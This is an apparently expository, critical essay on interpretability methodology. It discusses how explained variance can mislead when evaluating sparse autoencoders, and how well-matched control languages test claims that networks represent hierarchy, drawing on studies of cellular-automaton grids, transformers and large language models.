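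No single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every test. The paper's main claim, that the baselines match trained autoencoders, relies on choosing the best baseline separately for each test. Explained variance separated trained from handicapped autoencoders better than the other scores did. The trained ones were significantly ahead on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts.

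The strongest baseline is also only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has a learned component 0.6 times its full length. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the other two scores in the table fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

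The artificial data shows more clearly that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They recommend reporting results for the handicapped versions next to those for any new design.

### Simple features take up more variance

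Explained variance would still be a useful guide if a feature's share of the variance reflected its importance to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits to answer two unrelated questions, an easy one about whether a particular digit was a 1 and a hard one about whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each answer had its own output, and the networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists, so the two features were equally important to the task.

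Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two distinct clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, but no visible pattern for the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard answer took at least four directions.

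The hard feature was small, but the network used it. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answers to the hard question without changing its answers to the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. Changing the hard answers also took a smaller shift than changing the easy answers did along the easy feature's direction.

Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several different ways, so the variance may be spread over intermediate steps that don't match the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the network on the hard feature first and counted the variance from every combination of that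 feature's four digits. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested at most ten deep. The transformers had to report several properties of each string, including its maximum depth and the type of its first bracket. Depth explained the most variance in the part of the network that reads the string. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket explained the most, although identifying it doesn't require tracking how the brackets are nested. A researcher who measured activations in only one of these places would get a misleading picture of how much the network relies on nesting.

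The preference for simple features isn't universal. In one set of image experiments, colour was easier to learn, but shape accounted for more variance in residual networks, a common design in which layers pass their input forward alongside their output. In the small networks, some combinations of training methods also removed or slightly reversed the preference.

Conversely, some detectable features have no effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that the small language model Pythia-70M marks plural nouns with more features than affect its choice of verb.

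Ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that most directions in their small network are noise that has no effect on its answers, so noise would dominate a method that gave every direction equal weight. They also warn that altering activations in experiments doesn't automatically help, because researchers usually choose what to alter by looking for high variance.

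### When a few activations dominate

In large language models, a tiny number of activations can account for nearly all the variance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of units with activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These massive activations occur mainly at one position in the text and barely change from one text to another. They draw attention to a particular position regardless of its content, and removing them can make the model worse, but they carry little information about the text.

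Because variance squares each deviation, it magnifies such outliers. If a layer has 1,000 units whose activations each have a variance of 1, its total variance is 1,000. If one unit's activation then jumps to 1,000 on one token in every hundred, the jumps add 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900, so about 91% of the variance comes from one unit on 1% of the tokens.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this effect in ten language models. In the middle layers, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Leaving out the first position in each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changed it in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stayed at 99.7%.

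Such a direction can make a poor description look excellent. If w is its share of the variance, the law of averages over directions gives

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. The unexplained share of the variance outside that direction is then about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

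The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked each autoencoder's features by how much the language model's performance dropped when they were removed. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start. Each autoencoder had represented the dominant direction with a different combination of features.

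The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the direction back. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across runs in the affected models. The error outside the dominant direction also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. For existing autoencoders, reporting explained variance with and without the dominant direction requires no retraining.

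Wei's grid avoids this distortion because no activation can exceed 1. For a string of twelve tokens, a grid with one cell at 1 and the other 77 at 0 has a variance of only 0.013, so the values above 0.1 for the context-free languages must come from many cells.

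## When a regular-language task is a fair control

A fair control task differs from the main task only in whether it requires hierarchy. Any other difference could also explain why the pattern is missing from the control. Wei's two controls differ from the arithmetic task in several ways, and other regular languages would make much tougher tests.

### Matching a control to the main task

The two tasks should use the same tokens. Each cell's input is a pair of tokens, so a larger vocabulary gives the grid more inputs to respond to. The tasks should also have similar numbers of legal strings, of similar lengths, and their illegal strings should be equally hard to spot. Both networks should reach the same accuracy, since a flat grid is weak evidence if the network failed to learn its task.

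| | a\* | a\*b\* | Dyck-1 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of token in legal strings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Legal strings of 1 to 12 tokens | 12 | 90 | 196 | 1,160 |
| Can neighbouring tokens settle the answer? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reported accuracy at these lengths | none | none | none | 100% |

The string counts follow from the definitions. The language a\*b\* has n + 1 strings of length n, because the switch from a to b can come at any of n + 1 places. The arithmetic grammar allows 1, 3, 11, 45, 197 and 903 strings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 tokens. It allows none of even length, since an expression has one more id than operators and its brackets come in pairs. An even number of tokens is therefore enough to reject a string under the arithmetic grammar, whereas a\*b\* has strings of every length.

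By these standards, a\* is a poor control. It has one legal string per length, and its uniform input tends to keep the variance low anyway.

The closest match is between a\*b\* and Dyck-1, which have two tokens each and similar numbers of legal strings. But checking each pair of neighbouring tokens is enough to tell whether a string is legal in a\*b\*, because the only illegal pair is ba. The same check fails for Dyck-1, where all four pairs, ((, (), )( and )), occur in legal strings and a bracket's partner may be eleven places away. So even these two languages differ in how far apart related tokens can be, as well as in hierarchy.

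Illegal strings are harder to match. Delétang and colleagues point out that no formal recipe exists for choosing a finite set of illegal strings sufficient to teach a language. They avoided the problem by having networks compute an output from each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. For a task like Wei's, one can change a single token in a legal string and discard the result if it is still legal. Using this method for both the control and the main task would at least make the errors equally small.

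### Regular languages that are hard to learn

Parity is the language of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. A two-state machine recognises it by switching state at every 1. But flipping any one symbol changes the answer, so on random strings a network that misses one symbol cannot do better than chance.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, matched brackets and other tasks. They used one four-layer design on strings of 8 to 256 symbols, with five runs per setting. The networks failed at parity even on eight-symbol strings. After training on 65,536 examples, they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those same examples right, although there are only 256 different strings of that length to memorise. On brackets nested up to four deep, with one or two kinds of bracket, at least one run passed 90%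 at every length.

Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is training. They favour a theory by Hahn and Rofin about sensitivity, the average number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Parity on n symbols has a sensitivity of n. The theory implies that when sensitivity is this high, the weights that solve the task are isolated, so training is unlikely to reach them.

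The majority task is to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, and its sensitivity grows only like √n. The transformers learned it at every length, and some still solved it on strings eight times longer than any they were trained on. No finite-state machine can recognise majority, because it would have to track the lead of the 1s, which can grow without limit. The transformers therefore learned the non-regular language easily but had difficulty with the regular one.

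Some of the gap between parity and brackets may arise because the network had a target at every position in the bracket tasks but only one answer for the whole string in parity. A graph task in the same study became learnable once every edge had its own target. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained transformers with the running parity as a target at every position, and probes could read the parity with increasing accuracy across layers.

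Tracking permutations is harder still, at least in theory. In a simple case, three cups stand in a row and the language has two symbols, one that swaps the first two cups and one that swaps the last two. A string belongs to the language if the cups end up in their original order. Three cups have only six possible orders, so six states are enough, but the network has to track the sequence of swaps and can't just count them. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and the language is still regular.

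As Altabaa and colleagues explain, the five-cup problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count their inputs. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups over strings of every length. Matching brackets to any depth is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't apply. In training, however, the small transformers learned to match brackets of unlimited depth only in strings of up to 64 symbols.

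Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out which regular languages transformers can learn from short strings and then apply to long ones. Their criterion is whether the language can be recognized in C-RASP, a simple programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. They proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that can be built from bracket languages of limited depth, so shallow brackets are a basic ingredient of the regular languages that transformers handle well.

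The experiments covered 125 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near 100% on languages that met the criterion, but collapsed on the others once strings were slightly longer than those in training. A language's appearance is a poor guide to whether it meets the criterion. For example, (ab+bbaa)\* and (ab+aabb)\* both consist of short blocks repeated any number of times, but transformers did much better on long strings from one than from the other.

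Yang and colleagues measured transformers at their best. They picked the best settings for each language, tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five that learned the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of the five. Altabaa and colleagues ran five seeds per setting and found that performance on shallow brackets did not carry over to much longer strings. A single control run may therefore fail on a language that the architecture can learn.

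A task's difficulty also depends on the architecture. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state, can recognise every regular language even with fixed numerical precision, and that transformers can't. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks trained on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols got 100% on longer strings, while transformers got 52.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

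The recurrent networks also developed an orderly internal pattern on this regular task. When Delétang and colleagues plotted the states of one of them, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol, although two clusters would have been enough. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* describes how such order can arise. As a recurrent network learns parity, its internal states merge until they work like a finite-state machine. So the absence of a pattern on a\*b\* doesn't hold for all regular languages.

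### Parity on a grid

A neural cellular automaton can learn parity too. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), Wei trained one with a single row of cells and a few dozen parameters on strings of 16 symbols. It then computed the running parity correctly on longer strings, including one of a million symbols. However, Wei trained it with the correct next value for every cell, whereas the arithmetic grid has a single target in the corner, so parity might be much harder to learn on the grid. Wei also doesn't report a variance for the parity network.

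If the grid did learn parity, its variance would probably be high. Suppose the cell in row i and column j held the parity of tokens i through j. A local rule could do this, since each cell would only have to copy the value on its left and flip it if token j is a 1. On the string 0110, four of the ten cells in the upper triangle would hold a 1, for a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. That is higher than the 0.191 Wei measured for arithmetic, even though parity has no hierarchy.

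The network might instead use as few cells as possible. Suppose only the top row carried the running parity of a twelve-symbol string and every other cell stayed at 0. About six of the 78 cells would hold a 1, and the variance would be about 0.07, still 14 times the variance for a\*b\*.

### Brackets without a stack

Bracket tasks vary in difficulty, as regular languages do. Dyck-1 requires only a running count, and so does reporting the current nesting depth, even with several kinds of bracket. As Jiang points out, a network can report the depth without tracking which brackets are open. The strings ([ and [( have the same depth but require different closing brackets, so even perfect depth tracking doesn't show that a network represents the stack's contents.

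Limiting the depth makes brackets regular. Yang and colleagues define the limited languages step by step, writing a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one:

D₁ = (ab)\*

Dₖ₊₁ = (a Dₖ b)\*

D₁ allows () but not (()), D₂ allows both, and each later language allows one more level of nesting. All of these languages are regular, even though those from D₂ on contain nested brackets.

Wei trained on strings of at most twelve tokens, whose brackets can't nest more than six deep, so eight states are enough for Dyck-1 at these lengths. Dyck-2 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 possible stacks, so with a state for errors it needs 128. Wei doesn't report accuracy for either bracket network, at these lengths or longer ones.

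Whether a language is regular or context-free is a separate question from whether it is flat or hierarchical. Brackets with a depth limit form a regular language that is hierarchical, while majority is context-free and not regular but involves no nesting. Comparing a regular language with a context-free one therefore tests for hierarchy only if the regular language is flat and the context-free one is hierarchical.

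### What the arithmetic network could do

The arithmetic language is not regular, because its brackets can nest without limit. But Wei's main network didn't learn the whole language. It handled expressions with at most one level of brackets and failed on deeper ones. The length tests couldn't detect this failure because they used flat strings.

Wei attributes the failure to the training data, in which nearly all the legal expressions were flat. In the language itself, more than half of the legal expressions with at most twelve tokens (600 of 1,160) nest at least two deep, and only 63 have no brackets. The shortage of deep expressions must therefore come from how Wei sampled them. The test samples at these lengths must also have contained very few deep expressions, or the network couldn't have scored 100%.

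A machine with four states can recognise every legal expression of depth 0 or 1. It has to track whether it is inside a pair of brackets and whether an operand (an id or a bracketed expression) must come next.

| State | id | + or × | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outside, needs an operand | go to B | reject | go to C | reject |
| B: outside, has an operand | reject | go to A | reject | reject |
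| C: inside, needs an operand | go to D | reject | reject | reject |
| D: inside, has an operand | reject | go to C | reject | go to B |

The machine starts in A and accepts a string if it ends in B. On (id + id) × id it passes through C, D, C, D, B, A and B, so it accepts. On ((id)) it reaches C and then rejects the second opening bracket. That is a mistake, since ((id)) is legal, but Wei's network also fails at this depth. For flat expressions, states A and B are enough. (These counts leave out the state for rejected strings, which would bring the totals to five and three.)

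The machine doesn't need the rule that multiplication comes before addition, either. Swapping + and × never changes whether an expression is legal, so a network can treat them as the same token. The grammar groups id + id × id into a hierarchy, but the machine can check that the string is legal without grouping it.

Finite-state machines have no limit on string length. Two states can handle a flat expression of any length, just as three states can handle a\*b\*. Wei is therefore wrong to describe the results on long strings as "past the boundary of any finite-state machine in the length direction".

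So the high variance of 0.191 comes from a network whose reported abilities fit a regular language. None of its reported results requires more than four states, which makes its variance weak evidence that the pattern is related to unlimited nesting. The network may still compute something richer than the four-state machine does, but which breaks down at depth two.

The problem is worse if Wei drew the 100 legal expressions used to measure variance in the same way as the training data, because most of them would then be flat. A flat expression is legal if it starts and ends with id and alternates ids and operators. A network can check this by looking at neighbouring tokens and the two ends. The same kind of local check is enough for a\*b\*, yet the variances for the two languages differ by a factor of about 40.

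Tracking the state of a simple machine could also produce a pattern much like the one Wei found. Suppose each column of the grid recorded the machine's state after the corresponding token, with 0 for A and 1 for B. On id + id × id, the columns for the three ids would be all 1s and the columns for the operators all 0s. The upper triangle would then contain nine 1s and six 0s, with a variance of 0.24. The grid would have vertical stripes, consistent with Wei's observation that cells in the same column tend to have similar values. The a\*b\* network shows that training doesn't always fill the grid this way, but a network could produce a striped grid on arithmetic without using hierarchy.

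### The network trained on deeper nesting

The architecture can do better with better training data. Wei trained another network on data in which about 30% of the examples had brackets nested two to four deep. It correctly handled purely nested strings, such as (((id))), up to depth 10, and expressions that varied in both depth and length up to depth 7.

This is much stronger evidence of hierarchical processing than anything from the main network. A machine that had learned only the depths in its training data would have failed at depth five. The network must have learned something that carries over to at least some new depths. That could be a running count rather than a stack, because there is only one kind of bracket. With a limit of ten levels, a machine with 22 states would be enough (two for each depth from zero to ten).

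Wei doesn't report this network's correlation with the CKY chart, and neither the paper nor the project page gives its variance. The case for the pattern therefore combines the variance measured in the main network with the second network's ability to handle nesting. Measuring the second network's grid would fill this gap. Wei's project page already runs both networks side by side in a browser, so comparing them on the same strings should be easy.

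Training on deeper brackets also made the network worse at long strings. Wei found the same trade-off in transformers. After standard training, the largest transformer scored 0% on ((id)), which has only five tokens. Training on deeper brackets let it handle purely nested strings up to depth 7, but its accuracy on 1,000-token strings fell from 100% to 75%. Wei concludes that the trade-off probably comes from the training procedure, since such different architectures show it.

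### Two languages against four

Wei's table separates the two regular languages perfectly from the four context-free ones. Suppose the type of language had nothing to do with grid variance, so that every ranking of the six languages was equally likely. There are

6 × 5 / 2 = 15

pairs that could come out lowest, and only one of them is a\* and a\*b\*. The chance of a perfect separation is therefore 1/15, or about 6.7%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. No result with two languages against four could do better on this test, however large the gap.

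The 1 in 105 chance for the fifteen training runs comes from counting the ten arithmetic runs as separate pieces of evidence. That is reasonable when testing whether the pattern forms regardless of the task, but all ten runs use the same context-free language. Testing a claim about regular and context-free languages in general requires more languages.

However, testing more languages of the same kinds wouldn't be enough. The gap between a\*b\* and Dyck-1 is too large to be measurement noise, but it doesn't show which difference between the languages caused it. If every regular control were as local as a\*b\*, distance would still explain the gap as well as hierarchy does. If the agreement sentences don't nest, one of the four "context-free" languages should be counted as regular, and the two groups are no longer separated.

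### A graded set of controls

A better design would include hard regular languages and a non-regular language without nested groups. Three hypotheses would then make different predictions. The default hypothesis is that the pattern forms in any trained grid. The difficulty hypothesis, in one testable version, is that it forms whenever the answer depends on combining tokens that are far apart. The hierarchy hypothesis is that it forms only when the task involves nested groups.

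| Task | Regular? | Default | Difficulty | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a\*b\* | yes | high | low | low |
| Flat expressions | yes | high | low | low |
| Parity | yes | high | high | low |
| Order of three cups | yes | high | high | low |
| Majority | no | high | high | low |
| Expressions up to depth 1 | yes | high | high | depends on the definition |
| Expressions with deep training | no | high | high | high |

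The entries are predictions of grid variance. Wei's result of 0.005 on a\*b\* already counts against the default hypothesis. Parity, the cups and majority would best distinguish the other two hypotheses. If networks learned all three tasks and their grids were flat, the hierarchy hypothesis would have passed a severe test. High variance on any of the three would show that the pattern can form without hierarchy.

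Expressions up to depth 1 are a difficult case for the hierarchy hypothesis because they form a regular language, yet a single level of brackets is already a small hierarchy. Anyone defending the hypothesis should decide before training whether one level counts as hierarchy. If it does, the relevant contrast is between flat and nested strings rather than between regular and context-free languages.

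The number of states can also be matched. Tracking five cups takes 120 states, close to the 128 that Dyck-2 needs at twelve tokens, but only the Dyck-2 brackets are nested. It is not known whether the grid can learn the five-cup task from a single target. If it can't, the three-cup version is a fallback.

Experimenters should run each task several times and fix the threshold between "low" and "high" variance in advance. A threshold of 0.05 would be reasonable, since it is well above the variance for a\*b\* and about half the variance for Dyck-1. With Wei's four context-free languages and five regular ones (a\*, a\*b\*, flat expressions, parity and three cups), there are 126 ways to choose which four languages have the highest variance, so the probability of a perfect separation by chance would be 1/126.

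The most closely matched control in the table is expressions up to depth 1. Researchers could keep Wei's five tokens, string lengths and sampling method. The only change would be to count any string with brackets nested two or more deep, such as ((id)), as illegal. The main network already handles depth 0 and 1 and fails beyond that, so its answers might hardly change. If the new network's variance were also near 0.19, a regular language would have produced Wei's pattern.

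## Experiments that change the grammar and keep the words

Languages of brackets and letters are hard to match because they differ in both symbols and structure. Sentences allow a closer comparison, since a researcher can keep the words and change only the rule for arranging them. "A woman reads a chapter" and "chapter a reads woman a" contain the same five words. If a network uses different parts to handle them, the choice of words can't be the reason.

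Neuroscientists ran this kind of experiment on people before anyone ran it on language models. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues tested German speakers who had no exposure to Italian or Japanese. The participants had to apply real rules of those languages, which depend on how words group into phrases, and invented rules that depended only on position, such as inserting a word at a fixed place in the sentence. They judged sentences more accurately under the real rules. According to *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, real rules also activated the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, while rules that ignored phrase structure did not.

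Activity in Broca's area doesn't necessarily indicate hierarchy, though. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition* cites studies in which the area was also involved in learning artificial grammars and sequences of movements. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* reports that the first imaging studies of artificial grammars used finite-state ones.

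### Three languages and a set of invented words

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) adapted this design in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 18 grammars, three hierarchical and three linear in each of English, Italian and Japanese, with 1,106 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences per grammar. A linear grammar here has a rule that refers to word positions.

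Each prompt gave the model ten labelled sentences from one grammar, five correct and five incorrect, followed by a new sentence to judge with "Yes" or "No". Guessing would score 50%. These are the averages over the six models and the three grammars of each kind:

| Words | Hierarchical grammars | Linear grammars |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 63% |
| Italian | 76% | 58% |
| Japanese | 76% | 70% |
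| Invented words | 66% | 57% |

The difference was statistically significant for English and Italian but not for Japanese. The largest model got 99% on two of the three Japanese linear grammars, so position rules aren't always hard for these models.

The last row of the table addresses familiarity. The models had been trained on a lot of ordinary text and probably very little that followed the linear rules, so their neurons might distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text rather than hierarchical from linear. To test this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced English words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". However, their examples keep "a", "the", "that" and "by", and "the snorfle" is still much closer to English than "snorfle the".

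One Italian grammar shows how strongly familiarity can interfere. Its rule makes the articles agree with the gender of the last noun, so "un donna legge un capitolo" counts as correct and "una donna legge un capitolo", which is good Italian, counts as incorrect. The models scored between 38% and 51% on this grammar. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that linear grammars would be harder for a language model even if it judged both kinds of sentence in the same way. The two kinds weren't matched for predictability either. In a workshop version with the same title, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2024) report that the hierarchical sentences were more predictable to the models than the linear ones, or about equally predictable.

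### Which neurons matter for which grammar

To find out whether the two kinds of grammar use different parts of a model, the researchers estimated how much each neuron affects the answer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the attention or feed-forward part of a layer outputs. For each test sentence they took its partner, the nearly identical sentence with the opposite answer. They then estimated what would happen if one neuron took the activation it has on the partner while everything else stayed the same:

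estimated effect = (slope of m with respect to the neuron) × (activation on the partner − activation on the sentence)

Here m is how much more strongly the model predicts the wrong answer than the right one. Swapping each activation would take a separate run per neuron, but the estimate needs only one run on each sentence and one backward pass, which gives the slopes for all the neurons at once.

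For each grammar, the researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the largest effects and compared these sets. In all three languages, two hierarchical grammars shared significantly more neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did. Two hierarchical grammars also shared more than two linear ones. The linear grammars' sets overlapped so little that together they contained about twice as many distinct neurons as the hierarchical grammars' sets.

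That is evidence against one kind of default, in which the model uses the same neurons for every yes-or-no question in this format. Concluding that hierarchy explains the overlap would also require ruling out other things that the hierarchical tasks share.

### The last word gives the answer away

The hierarchical tasks do share something else. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made every incorrect hierarchical sentence by swapping the last two words of a correct one. As a result, the last word is enough to tell the two apart:

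| English grammar | Kind | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect if it ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | hierarchical | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a | an article |
| Subordinate | hierarchical | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | the same sentence, but ending in "chapter the" | an article |
| Passive | hierarchical | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a | an article |
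| Negation | linear | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't | a negation |
| Inversion | linear | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman | a noun |
| Wh-word | linear | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? | a question word |

The paper doesn't discuss this shortcut, but it follows from the published examples. All three hierarchical tasks can be solved without phrase structure by rejecting any sentence that ends in an article, while the three linear tasks each have a different solution. A model that used only the last word of each sentence could therefore use similar neurons for the hierarchical grammars and more scattered ones for the linear grammars, which is what the researchers found. The shortcut also works with the invented words, because those sentences keep their articles. This could explain why the neurons for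 hierarchical English overlapped strongly with those for its invented counterpart.

Researchers could test this explanation with scrambled word lists. They could label each list by whether it ends in an article, then look for the neurons that matter for that label. If these were largely the neurons that the hierarchical grammars share, researchers could explain the overlap without grammar.

Inversion is also a weaker contrast than its name suggests, because reversing a sentence keeps the words of each phrase together. In "chapter a reads woman a", each article is still next to its noun, and one could draw the original sentence's tree in mirror image.

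### Removing the neurons

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then replaced the activations of the selected neurons with their averages and repeated the test. If each set served only its own kind of grammar, removing the hierarchical set should do more damage to hierarchical judgements, and removing the linear set should do more damage to linear ones. The table gives the p-value for the difference between the two removals, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of set made no difference:

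| Words | Hierarchical judgements | Linear judgements |
|---|---|---|
| English | under 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Italian | under 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Invented (removing the English sets) | 0.004 | 0.41 |

The results supported only half of the prediction. Removing the hierarchical set damaged hierarchical judgements more than removing the linear set did, but the two removals did not differ significantly in their effect on linear judgements. In Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model, the damage wasn't selective in either direction.

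Two features of the design make the second column hard to interpret. English accuracy on the linear grammars started only 13 points above guessing, compared with 34 points for the hierarchical ones, so it had much less room to fall. The researchers also reduced the linear set to the size of the hierarchical one, which left about half of the linear neurons in place.

The first column shows that the models use the hierarchical set for these judgements, subject to the usual limits of removal experiments. But neurons that detect a final article would pass this test too.

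### Training on text with and without layers

A model pretrained on internet text will always have had more exposure to one of the grammars. Training on artificial text avoids this. In March 2026, researchers compared small transformers trained on two kinds of artificial text. The models had 17 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

One kind came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which assigns a probability to each choice of rule. The grammar built documents from sections, sections from paragraphs, and paragraphs from sentences with subjects, verbs and objects. Each document had its own word order. The other kind came from a sequential baseline, an n-gram process that chooses each word based only on the few words before it.

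The researchers looked for three phenomena that others had found in large language models:

- Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.
- Function vectors are activations that summarise a task from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word.
- The Hydra effect occurs when other components make up for one that has been removed.

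All three rose abruptly during training, from almost nothing to nearly full strength. Hierarchical text favoured induction heads more strongly than sequential text did. But induction heads can also form in transformers trained on Markov processes, where the next symbol depends only on recent ones, so for induction heads the difference between the two kinds of text is one of degree.

To check that the models were comparable, the researchers compared their training errors, which fell along roughly similar curves, although one began with a plateau. Similar curves don't mean that the texts were equally predictable, and the researchers didn't match word frequencies. In the hierarchical text, the second most common word of a given type was about half as common as the first. Frequencies fell off more steeply in the n-gram process.

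A smaller experiment used more closely matched models. The researchers trained ten pairs of transformers. Both models in a pair had the same random seed, vocabulary and sequence length, but one was trained on hierarchical sequences and the other on flat ones. For each phenomenon, the researchers compared the final value, the peak and the average over 5,000 training steps. With only one of these measurements, they could have mistaken a pattern that formed later or faded earlier for one that was absent.

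The hierarchical data in both experiments also contain hidden settings that affect words far apart, which the flat data lack. A document's word order, for instance, applies from its first sentence to its last. The researchers' mathematical argument for induction heads and function vectors relies on this long-range effect, and the argument would also hold for a single hidden setting with no layers beneath it. They present hierarchy as sufficient for the three phenomena, not as necessary. The comparison is therefore evidence that the phenomena depend on the training text and not just on the architecture. Attributing them to hierarchy would require testing a third kind of text, in which each document has its own word order but no sections, paragraphs or phrases.

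### One set of sentences that fits two rules

Another way to keep the words fixed is to train on sentences that fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule, and then test on sentences where the rules disagree. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025), did this with transformers trained from scratch on five tasks. In one, the network turns a statement into a question:

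- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
- Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

The network could learn to move the auxiliary verb that belongs to the main verb (the hierarchical rule) or the first auxiliary in the sentence (the linear rule). Both rules give the right question here. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives the wrong question, "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" On a test set of such sentences, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

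Ahuja and colleagues varied what the network had to predict. In language modelling, it predicted every word from the words before it. In the other four versions, it predicted less, such as only the words of the question or only the auxiliary that should come first. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on new sentences of the kind they had trained on, but only those trained on language modelling did well on the disambiguating sentences in all five tasks. On English questions, they averaged about 76%, and some runs reached 100%. The best alternative averaged 60% on that task, after the researchers had tried many network sizes.

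The same architecture can learn the same task without following the hierarchical rule, so that rule is not a default. The reason for the difference is less certain. It may be that language modelling provides a target at every word, since the transformer experiments on graphs and parity suggest that extra targets can make a task learnable. It may also be that the training data for language modelling included statements like the one about the singing walrus, with the instruction to copy them. The version that predicted only the first auxiliary couldn't use copying examples, so it was trained on no sentences of that form.

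### Two rules in the same network

Ahuja and colleagues also switched off some of the networks' attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention. They searched for heads to remove from a partly trained network that scored only 30% on the disambiguating questions. Removing one set of heads left a smaller network that scored 100% on those questions. Removing another set left one that scored 0% on them but still scored 100% on ordinary questions, as a network following the linear rule would. Both rules were present in the same network, and both kinds of smaller network could still be found for the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

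The search was flexible enough that it might find a hierarchical part in any network, so the researchers also ran it on networks with random weights, where it found no part that did better than guessing. They also changed the grammar of the training data by supplementing the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only one of the two rules. When the added examples fit only the hierarchical rule, the search no longer found a part that followed the linear rule. When the added examples fit only the linear rule, the search never found a part that scored 100% on both kinds of question.

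This last comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to a matched control. The architecture, the vocabulary and most of the training sentences stay the same, but the hierarchical part disappears when the evidence favours the linear rule. This supports more than "not a default", because the change in the data concerns which rule is right. The network may still have learned a shortcut that agrees with the hierarchical rule, rather than the rule itself. For example, "move the first auxiliary that doesn't come right after *who* or *that*" also handles the singing walrus. This shortcut fails on "My walrus that the dogs do chase does move", so sentences of this form are especially useful in a test.

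### Which grammar explains the data most simply

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours hierarchy because a hierarchical grammar is often the simplest good explanation of the whole text. They tested this on subject-verb agreement, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun, "yaks".

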